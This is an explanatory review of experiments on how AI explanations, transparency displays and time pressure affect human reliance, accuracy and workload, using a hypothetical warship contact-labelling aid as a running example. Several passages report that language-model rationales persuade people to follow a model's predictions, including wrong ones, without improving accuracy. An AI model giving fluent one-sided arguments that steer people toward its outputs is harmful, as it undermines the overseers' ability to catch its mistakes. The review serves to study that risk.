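The rationales made no clear difference to accuracy, but they affected how often people followed the model. Participants who read neutral rationales followed it significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. The increase was less certain for the persuasive version. The effect seemed to weaken with the extreme version, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off, although the researchers had expected people to follow the model more as the rationales became more persuasive. A developer who asks a language model for a plain, neutral explanation may therefore still get one that persuades people to follow the model.

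People followed the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, most clearly when they saw only the prediction. Those who also saw rationales accepted more predictions, but many of the additional ones were wrong. This would explain why their accuracy did not rise, even though the model was right about 67 to 76 per cent of the time. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs confirmation.

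The rationales also gave participants little to check. The model wrote them from the same kind of facts that were already on the screen, so participants got an argument for the prediction but no new evidence about the person. The rationales did not improve accuracy, which is what Fok and Weld's account would predict.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested written rationales with 228 evaluators, who made 3,002 decisions about 48 real entries to an innovation competition. They made some decisions without AI support, some with only an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a rationale.

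Evaluators with AI support were 19 per cent more likely to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding a rationale to the recommendation made them more likely to follow it but did not improve their decisions. They were more likely to agree when the rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, which suggests that they took coherence as a sign of quality.

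Later accounts of the experiment differ on whether AI advice with explanations improved decisions. According to the 2025 abstract, evaluators who received AI recommendations, with or without explanations, made better decisions than those with no AI support. The Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat* also reports that both kinds of support improved screening. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the paper in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. In every version, adding explanations brought no improvement over recommendations alone.

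Wright also reports that rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In this experiment, a decision counted as "wrong" if it differed from the panel's. Experts can disagree about whether an idea is promising, so the panel's judgment is a less certain benchmark than the true identity of an aircraft.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company's summary of the research, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75 per cent of the time whether or not it gave rationales, compared with 54 per cent when they worked alone. If those figures are right, the rationales hardly changed how often people agreed overall. They mainly changed which recommendations people followed, so a tester who measured only total agreement would have missed the effect.

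Lane and colleagues describe the screening as work under high cognitive load, which may have made a ready-made argument more attractive. Experiments that impose deadlines or competing tasks can test that possibility more directly.

### Trust and responsibility

Explanations may also help people check advice while persuading them to accept it. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether used cars cost more or less than $15,000. Participants judged 12 cars with advice from a model and received no feedback on their answers. About half of them also saw SHAP attributions.

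The original model was 98 per cent accurate. To study how people respond to errors, the researchers altered some of its inputs so that exactly half of its advice was wrong. They then counted how often participants' final decisions switched from a wrong initial judgement to the AI's right answer (a positive consultation) or from a right initial judgement to the AI's wrong answer (a negative consultation).

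On average, participants made 0.6 positive and 1.0 negative changes over the 12 cars. The advice did more harm than good in this task, which is not surprising since it was wrong half the time.

Participants then rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the result. Matschak and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how these ratings related to negative changes.

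| Path from perceived transparency to negative changes | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through giving the AI responsibility | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people with similar levels of trust and similar views of who was responsible, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes, which fits the idea that explanations help people check advice. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible. Both were linked to more harmful changes, and these links outweighed the benefit. Persuasion isn't the only possible reason, because an operator who isn't convinced that the label is right may still stop checking if a mistake would seem to be the aid's responsibility.

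The experiment is weaker evidence about explanations themselves. The researchers randomly assigned who received the attributions, but not how transparent people found the AI. Participants who already trusted the AI may have called it transparent for that reason. The explanations raised perceived transparency only modestly, and the correlation between receiving them and making harmful changes was 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people. The results suggest how explanations might cause overreliance, but do not firmly establish that they did so here.

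### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference matters. Haag could not test the effects of the AI's accuracy, the validity of its explanations or people's familiarity with AI, because too few studies reported these factors or the studies varied too little in them.

| Experiment | How often the AI was right | What people could check | Result |
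|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Set by the researchers | A suggested route through the maze | Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes |
| Incomes and exam results (Marusich and colleagues) | About 67 to 76 per cent | Little beyond the facts already shown | People followed the AI more, with no clear change in accuracy |
| Car prices (Matschak and colleagues) | 50 per cent | Whether the influence of each feature seemed reasonable | No clear overall effect of the explanations on harmful changes |
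| Innovation entries (Lane and colleagues) | Measured against an expert panel | Factual criteria more easily than matters of judgement | Compliance rose, but decisions were no better than with bare advice |

How much an explanation affects acceptance probably depends heavily on the task. Anyone can check a route marked through a maze, but no one can quickly check a prediction about whether a student will pass a course. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on what appears to be the same innovation experiment, compared two kinds of criteria within a single task: objective ones, which concern measurable facts, and subjective ones, which depend on opinion. Adding a rationale led evaluators to follow the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria but made no significant difference on objective ones.

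When the advice was to reject an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on the recommendation were also more likely to overrule it. This does not prove that reading closely caused them to disagree, because people may click more when they already doubt the advice. But the pattern is consistent with people using explanations to check the advice.

Expertise could help or hinder people in judging advice. An experienced air-defence officer may know that a descent at 240 knots is normal near the coastal airport, and so spot a weak reason that a novice would miss. The same officer may also reject good advice because they are confident in their own judgement. Lane and colleagues found similar effects among 72 experts and 156 community screeners, but they classed people as experts if they were employees, sponsors or reviewers of the organisation running the competition, which does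 not necessarily make someone an expert in health innovations. The people who judged incomes, exam results and car prices were recruited through the research recruitment website Prolific, so their results are weak evidence about trained operators.

If an aid is much more accurate than the operator, almost anything that makes the operator accept more of its labels will raise accuracy, including pure persuasion. Haag reports a large gain over no advice, which suggests that many experiments used an AI that was more accurate than the participants. A small average benefit from explanations is therefore not proof that they helped participants check the AI's answers.

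In the example of 100 contacts, this can quickly reverse if the aid becomes less accurate while the operator's hit rate and overreliance rate stay the same.

| Share of labels that are right | Label only | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 89.0% correct | 90.0% correct | 92.0% correct |
| 50 per cent | 62.8% correct | 54.4% correct | 77.8% correct |

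The persuasive explanation raises accuracy only while the aid is right more than about 86 per cent of the time. Real operators might become more cautious if they noticed a change, but they would need some way of learning that the labels were wrong. An aid trained in one region could be less accurate in another for a long time before anyone at sea found out.

Finally, explanations differ in how much they reveal about mistakes. They can help an operator tell right labels from wrong ones only if the explanations for wrong labels look different at least some of the time. A language model that can argue equally fluently for either label doesn't give the operator that help. Information about uncertainty can help, and Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment in which it improved people's decisions compared with a prediction alone.

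This may be why the choice between attributions, examples and counterfactuals made so little difference in Haag's analysis. An attribution that reveals a faulty altitude reading could be more useful than a counterfactual that hides it, but for the next contact the counterfactual could be more useful. Testers of the warship's aid could show operators the explanations for a mix of labels known to be right or wrong, and see whether the operators can identify the wrong ones.

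## What explanations cost in time and mental effort

Reading an explanation takes time, whether or not it changes the decision. If an operator has radio messages to answer and contact 41 arrives in four minutes, reading an explanation leaves less time for other tasks. Explanations may not increase overall workload, though, because reading one may save the operator other work.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) points out that operators should find an aid easier to judge if the display shows what it is doing and why, because they have less to work out and remember. If this saves enough effort, explanations could help operators supervise an aid without cancelling the benefit of having one, a possibility the review calls a "free lunch".

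These invented times for contact 41 show how an explanation could either save time or cost it.

| Seconds spent | Label only | Bar chart beside the label | Written rationale in another window | Bar chart, label accepted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and reading the explanation | 0 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Looking up sensor readings | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Weighing the evidence | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
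| Total | 18 | 12 | 19 | 4 |

The bar chart saves time because it shows the operator which reading to look up. The written rationale saves just as much searching, but finding and reading it takes more time than it saves. The fastest operator is one who glances at the chart and accepts the label without checking it, and that operator would probably also report the lowest workload.

### How researchers measure workload

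The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed they felt), effort, frustration and their own performance, where a high rating means they did badly. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, used the full version, in which people also compare the six in pairs and choose which of each pair contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times someone chooses a scale becomes its weight:

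NASA-TLX score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

An invented operator might give these ratings for a watch without explanations and a watch with them.

| Scale | Weight | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 70 | 78 |
| Temporal demand | 4 | 60 | 50 |
| Effort | 3 | 65 | 65 |
| Performance | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Frustration | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 |
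| NASA-TLX score | | 59 | 59 |

The explanation made the watch more mentally demanding but less rushed, and these changes cancelled out in the overall scores. A tester who reported only those scores would conclude that the explanation had no effect. Individual scales can be misleading too. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, more text on the screen raised the overall score mainly because participants rated physical demand higher. The experimenters suspected that participants had counted the extra reading as physical work.

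A questionnaire at the end of a two-hour session may also miss two minutes of high workload in the middle. To avoid this, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked people to rate their workload from 1 to 10 after every decision, with five seconds to answer. However, these ratings give people an extra task.

Another method is to give people a second task, such as answering radio messages, and measure how well they do it. If they answer fewer messages when an explanation is on the screen, the explanation is probably taking up mental capacity they would otherwise use for the radio. But some people will keep up with the radio and neglect the contacts instead. The choice of second task also matters because, under Wickens's theory, spoken messages should reveal the effort of reading text better than the effort of studying a chart.

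Response time is hard to interpret because a slow decision may mean that the explanation was confusing or that the operator used it to check the label. Gegoff and colleagues and Tatasciore and colleagues timed only correct decisions. This prevented quick acceptance of wrong advice from making a display look efficient, but accepting correct advice without checking it could still have that effect.

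Eye trackers record signals that people cannot easily control, such as pupil size and how long their eyes rest on one spot. However, pupils also react to screen brightness, and people may look at a display longer simply because it contains more. Two experiments in the review measured how long people's eyes rested on each spot. One found that this time increased with a fuller display, and the other found no clear change.

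Workload ratings, decision times and the time left for the radio can all improve because the operator has stopped checking the aid. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (2016) reports signs of this in an experiment with a program that suggested changes to a convoy's route. Each participant saw one of three amounts of the program's reasoning. NASA-TLX scores fell slightly as the amount increased, which the researchers had not expected, but psychophysical measures of workload did not show the same pattern. The fullest version added ambiguous information, which increased both effort and complacent behaviour. A workload score therefore means little unless testers also report how many wrong labels operators accepted.

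### Three levels of transparency

Much of the evidence on workload comes from experiments on transparency, a broader idea than explanation. Eight of the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues used the Situation-Awareness Agent-based Transparency (SAT) model, which has three levels and comes from a 2014 report by the US Army Research Laboratory.

| Level | What the operator can see | Example for contact 41 |
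|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's goals and actions | "Label: hostile. Second transponder query sent; waiting for a reply." |
| 2 | The reasoning behind them | "Low altitude and no transponder reply raised the score most." |
| 3 | What the system expects to happen, and how uncertain this is | "Reaches the ship in about 4 minutes. Altitude reading is 60 seconds old." |

Level 2 is an explanation of the output. Levels 1 and 3 are closer to what the National Academies call display transparency.

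Experimenters usually add each level to the ones below it. Someone who sees Level 3 also sees Levels 1 and 2, so the results don't show the effect of Level 3 information alone. Researchers also disagree about which information belongs at each level. Some put the system's confidence in its advice at the highest level, but Tatasciore and colleagues treat it separately because a probability gives no insight into how the system works.

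### Early evidence that transparency need not raise workload

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues asked participants to direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a second-best plan. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

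In the results quoted by the National Academies, adding the agent's reasoning increased correct acceptance of its advice by 11 per cent and correct rejection by 12 per cent. Adding uncertainty information increased correct acceptance by a further 2 per cent and correct rejection by a further 14 per cent. Neither the ratings nor the objective measures showed an increase in workload, and people took no longer to respond. This was encouraging because earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but increased workload and slowed responses.

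The experiment was not conclusive. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations at each level, so one decision changed that person's correct rejection rate by 33 percentage points. It could also have missed a small increase in workload.

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers experiments in safety-critical work up to the start of 2021. Workload rose in only two of the 17. In the others that measured it, workload fell or did not clearly change. The pattern varied with what people had to do:

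- **Responding to proposals (six experiments).** Three found that people accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones, and none found a change in workload. Response times rose in one experiment, fell in two and stayed the same in another.
- **Supervising a system and stepping in when necessary (five experiments).** Transparency tended to improve performance, and several experiments found lower workload.
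- **Only monitoring a system (six experiments).** The results were mixed, and few of the experimenters measured performance, since participants had little to do.

The first group is the most relevant because the warship's operator responds to proposals. However, "no change" in these experiments usually means no statistically significant change. The smallest experiment in the review had ten participants and could have missed a large effect. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the results into an overall estimate because experimenters reported their statistics too differently. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the work, typically students or members of the local community.

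In one experiment, participants felt less burdened when an automated wingman told them that it was going to support them or correct their mistakes. This may have been mainly because they were relieved to have help, rather than because the messages saved them reasoning.

### Showing the aid's calculations

Two later experiments, by teams that shared some members, found clearer savings. Participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Each factor had a stated importance, and conditions such as a thunderstorm could change the figures. An aid recommended one of the vehicles but sometimes overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect.

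Suppose a vehicle needs 40 minutes and a storm adds 14, but the aid adds only 10. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the simpler display would show the aid's final figure of 50, and participants would have to add 40 and 14 themselves to find the mistake. The fuller display would also show "+10" beside a storm symbol, so participants would only have to compare that number with the "+14" on the map.

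Gegoff and colleagues tested 193 people on 120 missions each. Those with the fuller display made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 18.0 seconds for the others, and their NASA-TLX workload scores averaged 53.0 instead of 57.6. Gegoff and colleagues think their display saved effort because it used symbols and bar graphs, whereas most earlier experiments used text.

Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 students 200 missions each, half with a basic display and half with a fuller one. The basic display showed only how heavily the aid weighted each factor. The aid was right 75 per cent of the time, and participants had up to 25 seconds for each decision.

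| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Over 100 missions, this amounts to about four more correct decisions, nearly all from people accepting correct advice. The fuller display showed the aid's mistakes, but people caught hardly any more of them.

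The fall in workload was small. In 20 practice missions without the aid, the same students had given an average rating of about 4.2 and chosen the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because they were fresher and less experienced during practice, but there is no sign that either display made the work feel easier than doing it alone. The students did decide faster with the aid.

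About half the students also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. They knew from their training that "highly confident" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. On average, this information did not improve accuracy or speed, or reduce workload, although the students did respond to it.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
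| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The two messages appeared equally often, so their effects roughly cancelled out. When the aid's confidence was high, people found the work easier and decided faster, but they caught fewer of its mistakes. They probably checked less, though nobody recorded what they looked at.

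Gegoff and colleagues found something similar when they varied the aid's reliability. With the fuller display, people rejected 76 per cent of wrong recommendations from an aid that was 65 per cent reliable, but only 65 per cent of those from an aid that was 90 per cent reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people checked the more reliable aid less often, which would be reasonable. They did not track eye movements, so they cannot rule out that people looked at the extra information and misunderstood it. The figure for the more reliable aid is imprecise, because each person saw at most 12 wrong recommendations from it.

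Even with this kind of task, the savings do not always appear. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two of their group's earlier experiments in which a fuller display did not change workload. They also cite one in which it made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

### When the reason adds little

An explanation may take little effort to read and still not be worth showing. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) analysed results from 126 people who had to find the one hostile ship among six on a simplified radar display. Participants moved their own ship and watched how the others responded. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its movements. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so participants had to watch for a while to be confident.

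After five moves, an aid began to highlight the most suspicious ship. Half the participants also saw a sentence explaining why, such as that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves. With the aid, people were right 75 per cent of the time, which was much better than without it but worse than the aid's own 87 per cent.

The stated reason made no clear difference to accuracy or to how many moves people made before deciding. People who saw it trusted the aid slightly more, rating their trust at 5.5 out of 7 rather than 5.0. They seem to have read the sentence at least once, since they paused for 2.3 seconds when it first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before.

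People may not have needed the reason. When they chose the right ship, they also identified its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time, with or without the sentence. The highlight had already shown them where to look, and they could see the rest for themselves. Alternatively, keeping track of six moving ships may have left them too little mental capacity to use what they read. Patton and colleagues did not ask for workload ratings, which makes it harder to choose between these explanations. The difference matters to designers because people who already know the reason need different information, while people who are overloaded may need the same information in a simpler form.

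People could have used a low count in the sentence as a sign that the aid might be wrong, because a ship that had behaved suspiciously on 8 of 15 moves was a weaker candidate than one that had done so on 13. But people who saw the counts followed wrong advice 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Highlights, bar charts and text

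The same information can take much longer to absorb in one format than in another. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants looked at a table of facts about a student and made a first choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Some also saw how much each fact had influenced the AI, shown as coloured highlights in the table, a bar chart or a written description.

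| Explanation | Time before the final choice, relative to no explanation | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 1.9 times as long | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times as long | 2.1 to 4.9 |
| Text | 4.0 times as long | 2.7 to 5.9 |

Spillner and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the formats. Text takes time to read, and people have to search a chart for the facts they want, whereas the highlights were in a table they had already studied. The figures are tentative because the researchers had set out to study trust and did this analysis after seeing the data. The groups with charts and text also took part in a later round with a different AI, which may account for some of the gap.

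People made their final choice in about half the time when the AI agreed with their first choice. In the statistical model's reference case, where the AI disagreed, the final choice took about 4 seconds without an explanation and about 16 seconds with a text explanation. If an operator with similar habits agreed with four out of five of the AI's labels, the final choice would take about 10 seconds on average with text explanations. About two-thirds of the time added by the explanations would be spent on labels the operator already agreed with, where reading the explanation is least likely to change the decision.

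Many participants did not read the explanations closely. In the later round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent missed it. The instruction was in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so the result doesn't show that people also ignored explanations when the AI disagreed with them.

The extra time spent on explanations did not clearly help people tell good advice from bad. Among people with no experience of AI who read text explanations, 77 per cent switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong, and 73 per cent switched when it was wrong and they were right.

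### Why the results differ

An explanation is most likely to save effort when it replaces work the person would have done anyway. People choosing between vehicles had to work out how each storm changed the figures, and the fuller display did part of that work. People predicting whether a student would drop out did not need to know how the AI had weighed the facts, so reading about it was extra work. An explanation for contact 41 would probably save effort if it collected readings from three screens, but add effort if it repeated readings already beside the label.

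Where the explanation appears may also matter. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues describes three experiments with licensed nuclear power plant operators. In two of them, information about automated equipment appeared next to that equipment on the operators' usual displays, together with other visual and spoken messages. Operators rated their workload lower and responded to problems faster. In the other experiment, information about a system that ran the whole plant appeared on separate displays. Operators noticed fewer deviations and checked the system less, but their workload ratings did not change, so a tester who relied on the ratings would have missed the harm.

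Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to watch the plant and the separate displays at once. But the type of automation had also changed, so the layout may not have been the cause. The National Academies report a general preference for simple, graphical displays integrated with the operator's other information, but call for more research on realistic military tasks.

The saving also depends on what the operator already knows. A trainee might take ten seconds to notice that contact 41 is low and closing, but an experienced officer would see it at a glance. Qualified operators may therefore save less than the students tested, although experts may also be quicker to find the one item they need. The students in the vehicle experiments also had an advantage over an operator on watch, because choosing a vehicle was their only task.

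## Using explanations under time pressure and competing tasks

An explanation can increase or reduce an operator's workload, and that workload also affects how the operator uses the explanation. Someone who would check contact 41's altitude on a quiet watch may ignore the explanation on a busy one, or accept it without checking.

### A time budget

Suppose an operator takes 12 seconds to judge a contact from its label and sensor readings. Reading an explanation adds 6 seconds and saves no other work. The operator spends this share of the watch on contacts:

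share of time busy = seconds per decision ÷ seconds between contacts

| New contact every | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |
| 15 seconds | 12 ÷ 15 = 80% | 18 ÷ 15 = 120% |

When a contact arrives every 20 seconds, an operator who reads the explanations has 2 seconds per contact left for the radio instead of 8. When one arrives every 15 seconds, that operator cannot keep up. After ten minutes, 40 contacts have arrived, the operator has finished 33, and about seven are waiting. The last of them will wait about two minutes, half the time contact 41 needs to reach the ship.

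Real contacts do not arrive at even intervals, so queues form even when the operator has time to spare on average. If contacts arrive at random and each decision takes the same time, queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on a contact:

average wait = share of time busy × seconds per decision ÷ (2 × (1 − share of time busy))

If a contact arrives every 20 seconds on average, the average wait is 0.6 × 12 ÷ 0.8 = 9 seconds without explanations and 0.9 × 18 ÷ 0.2 = 81 seconds with them. The explanation adds 6 seconds to each decision but 72 seconds to the average wait.

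An operator who gets a contact every 15 seconds can respond in several ways. The table assumes that checking the sensor readings takes 8 of the original 12 seconds.

| Response | Seconds per contact | Time busy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the explanation | 12 | 80% | The explanation cannot help. |
| Read the explanation but skip the check | 10 | 67% | The operator is likely to accept more wrong labels. |
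| Read, check and fall behind | 18 | 120% | About seven contacts are waiting after ten minutes. |

The operator could also read explanations for only some contacts. Reading half of them would take an average of 15 seconds per contact, which is just sustainable but leaves no time for the radio.

Skipping the check saves the most time, even compared with working without explanations.

### Deadlines, second tasks and hard decisions

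An operator may face a deadline, a second task such as using the radio, or a decision that is hard because the evidence fits more than one answer. More time may not make that decision easier, and an explanation that helps with one of these problems may not help with another.

To find out whether workload changes the value of an explanation, experimenters have to vary both the workload and whether operators receive an explanation. Suppose operators on a quiet watch reject 40 per cent of wrong labels without an explanation and 60 per cent with one. On a busy watch, they reject 35 per cent without and 45 per cent with. The explanation's benefit has fallen from 20 percentage points to 10. If every operator had received explanations, the experimenters would have seen only a fall from 60 to 45 per cent, and could not have told how much of it would have happened without explanations.

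### What deadlines do to reliance

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people recruited online to choose medicines for sick aliens. Each alien had its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so every case was a new logic puzzle with all the necessary information on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine in about 60 per cent of cases, an acceptable but inferior one in 20 per cent, and a wrong one in 20 per cent. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommendation.

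In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, with or without timers. One timer counted down the whole session and another allowed 60 seconds for each puzzle. People could still answer after the 60 seconds, but the timer turned red and counted into negative numbers.

| When the advice appeared | Score without → with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
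| Never | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| A random mix of these | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Overreliance here is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed. An inferior medicine earned half marks.

When the advice appeared with the puzzle, the timers nearly halved the time people took and raised overreliance by 18 percentage points. The average score hardly fell, because overreliance could lower it only on the 40 per cent of puzzles where the AI did not recommend the best medicine, and half of those recommendations still earned half marks. Showing the advice with the puzzle was the best arrangement under time pressure, judged by score and speed. A navy that cared mainly about how often its operators accepted wrong labels would rate it lower.

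When people had no advice, the timers lowered their scores by 15 points, so the AI's advice offset much of the effect of hurrying. The explanations' share of this benefit is unknown, because every recommendation came with an explanation.

In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. After working with timers, they kept up the faster pace even when the timers were gone. An operator who moves from a busy watch to a quiet one may therefore still treat explanations as if time were short.

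Time pressure can also increase one kind of mistake more than another. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that screeners in an experiment were correct 90.4 per cent of the time under low time pressure and 83.7 per cent under high pressure. Under high pressure, the share of target items they missed rose by 9.4 percentage points, while the share of target-free bags that they wrongly flagged rose by 4 points. If operators reacted in the same way, shorter deadlines would mainly cause them to miss more attackers.

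### Whether explanations still help against the clock

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) varied both the pressure and the explanation. They recruited 302 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 24 reviews, answering once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. The advice was right for half the reviews.

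One group saw only the advice. Another also saw LIME highlights, and a third read a short explanation generated by ChatGPT. The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the review was genuine or fake, but gave it no information about how the classifier had reached its label. It could have generated an explanation for either label.

For eight reviews, participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For another eight, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. For the rest, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Haduong and Smith measured reliance with two rates:

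correction rate = wrong first answers that people corrected ÷ wrong first answers followed by right advice

retention rate = right first answers that people kept ÷ right first answers followed by wrong advice

With the ordinary bonus, the written explanations improved both the correction rate and the retention rate. The time limit significantly lowered both rates for people with these explanations, cancelling the improvement. It also lowered both rates for people with LIME highlights, though less clearly. For people without explanations, it hardly affected the correction rate but lowered the retention rate.

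Haduong and Smith conclude that people rushed and relied more on the AI, and one participant admitted going along with it on timed reviews. But if people had only become more willing to follow the AI, they would have corrected more of their wrong answers, and they corrected fewer. Since both rates fell, people with written explanations seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad.

Most people had no need to rush under the time limit. People took about 20 seconds per review with the limit and about 30 seconds without it, so they typically gave up ten seconds they could have used. The threat of losing money slowed people down. They spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

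The effect of the explanations on accuracy is unclear. Haduong and Smith write that ChatGPT's explanations significantly improved accuracy, but in their table of results all three groups have the same accuracy, 55 per cent with the ordinary bonus and 52 per cent with the time limit. By those figures, people were barely better than chance even after seeing the advice.

An explanation may remain more useful under time pressure if people can check it against the task. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to accept or reject an aid's choice of uncrewed vehicle, with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision.

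The shorter limit made people less accurate and raised their workload ratings. A fuller display of the aid's reasoning improved accuracy, but it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter limit. These invented figures show how both can be true:

| | 25 seconds | 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 80% correct | 70% correct |
| Fuller display | 86% correct | 76% correct |

Here the fuller display improves performance by 6 percentage points at either deadline, but the shorter deadline lowers it by 10 points with either display, so people with the fuller display and 12 seconds do worse than people with the basic display and 25 seconds. A navy with figures like these should still buy the fuller display, but not expect it to make up for a shorter deadline.

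### Pathologists with ten seconds

Trained staff also rely more on advice when time is short. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology staff, including pathologists and trainees, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI gave no explanations, so the experiment concerns only the use of advice.

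| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Alignment with the AI | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Right judgements reversed after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Alignment measures how far people moved from their first estimate towards the AI's:

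alignment = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI's estimate|)

For example, if someone first estimated 20 per cent and the AI estimated 40 per cent, an alignment of 0.49 would give a final answer of about 30 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for an alignment of 0.55. The countdown's effect was statistically significant but small.

An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum share of tumour cells for a type of DNA test. The countdown did not make harmful reversals more common, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth than without it. This difference could be due to chance, because there were only 19 cases in each condition. Some reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people's estimates of the same image can change over two weeks and no group repeated the task without AI.

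The resulting rate of about 7 per cent is not directly comparable with the higher overreliance rates in other experiments, which count only the cases where the AI was wrong. The 7 per cent is a share of all the estimates people made with AI, including those where the AI was right.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the person's own first estimate did. The AI's influence grew under the countdown. People with more professional experience relied on the AI less, as did people who had been more confident when working alone. People who were more confident in their AI-assisted answers relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with it reassured them.

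### Why a deadline can also reduce reliance

Time pressure can make people depend more or less on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment that found an increase and another that found a decrease.

The effect may depend on which part of the decision the deadline shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first answered alone and then saw an AI's advice. Having less time to study the problem had no consistent effect on reliance, but having less time to reconsider usually reduced it. That makes sense if people under pressure choose the easiest answer to reach. Accepting the advice saves time for someone who is still undecided, but people who have already decided can save time by ignoring it.

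The warship's aid displays its label before the operator has formed a view of contact 41, so a short deadline would probably increase the operator's reliance on the label. If the label arrived a minute after the operator had decided, a short deadline might reduce that reliance.

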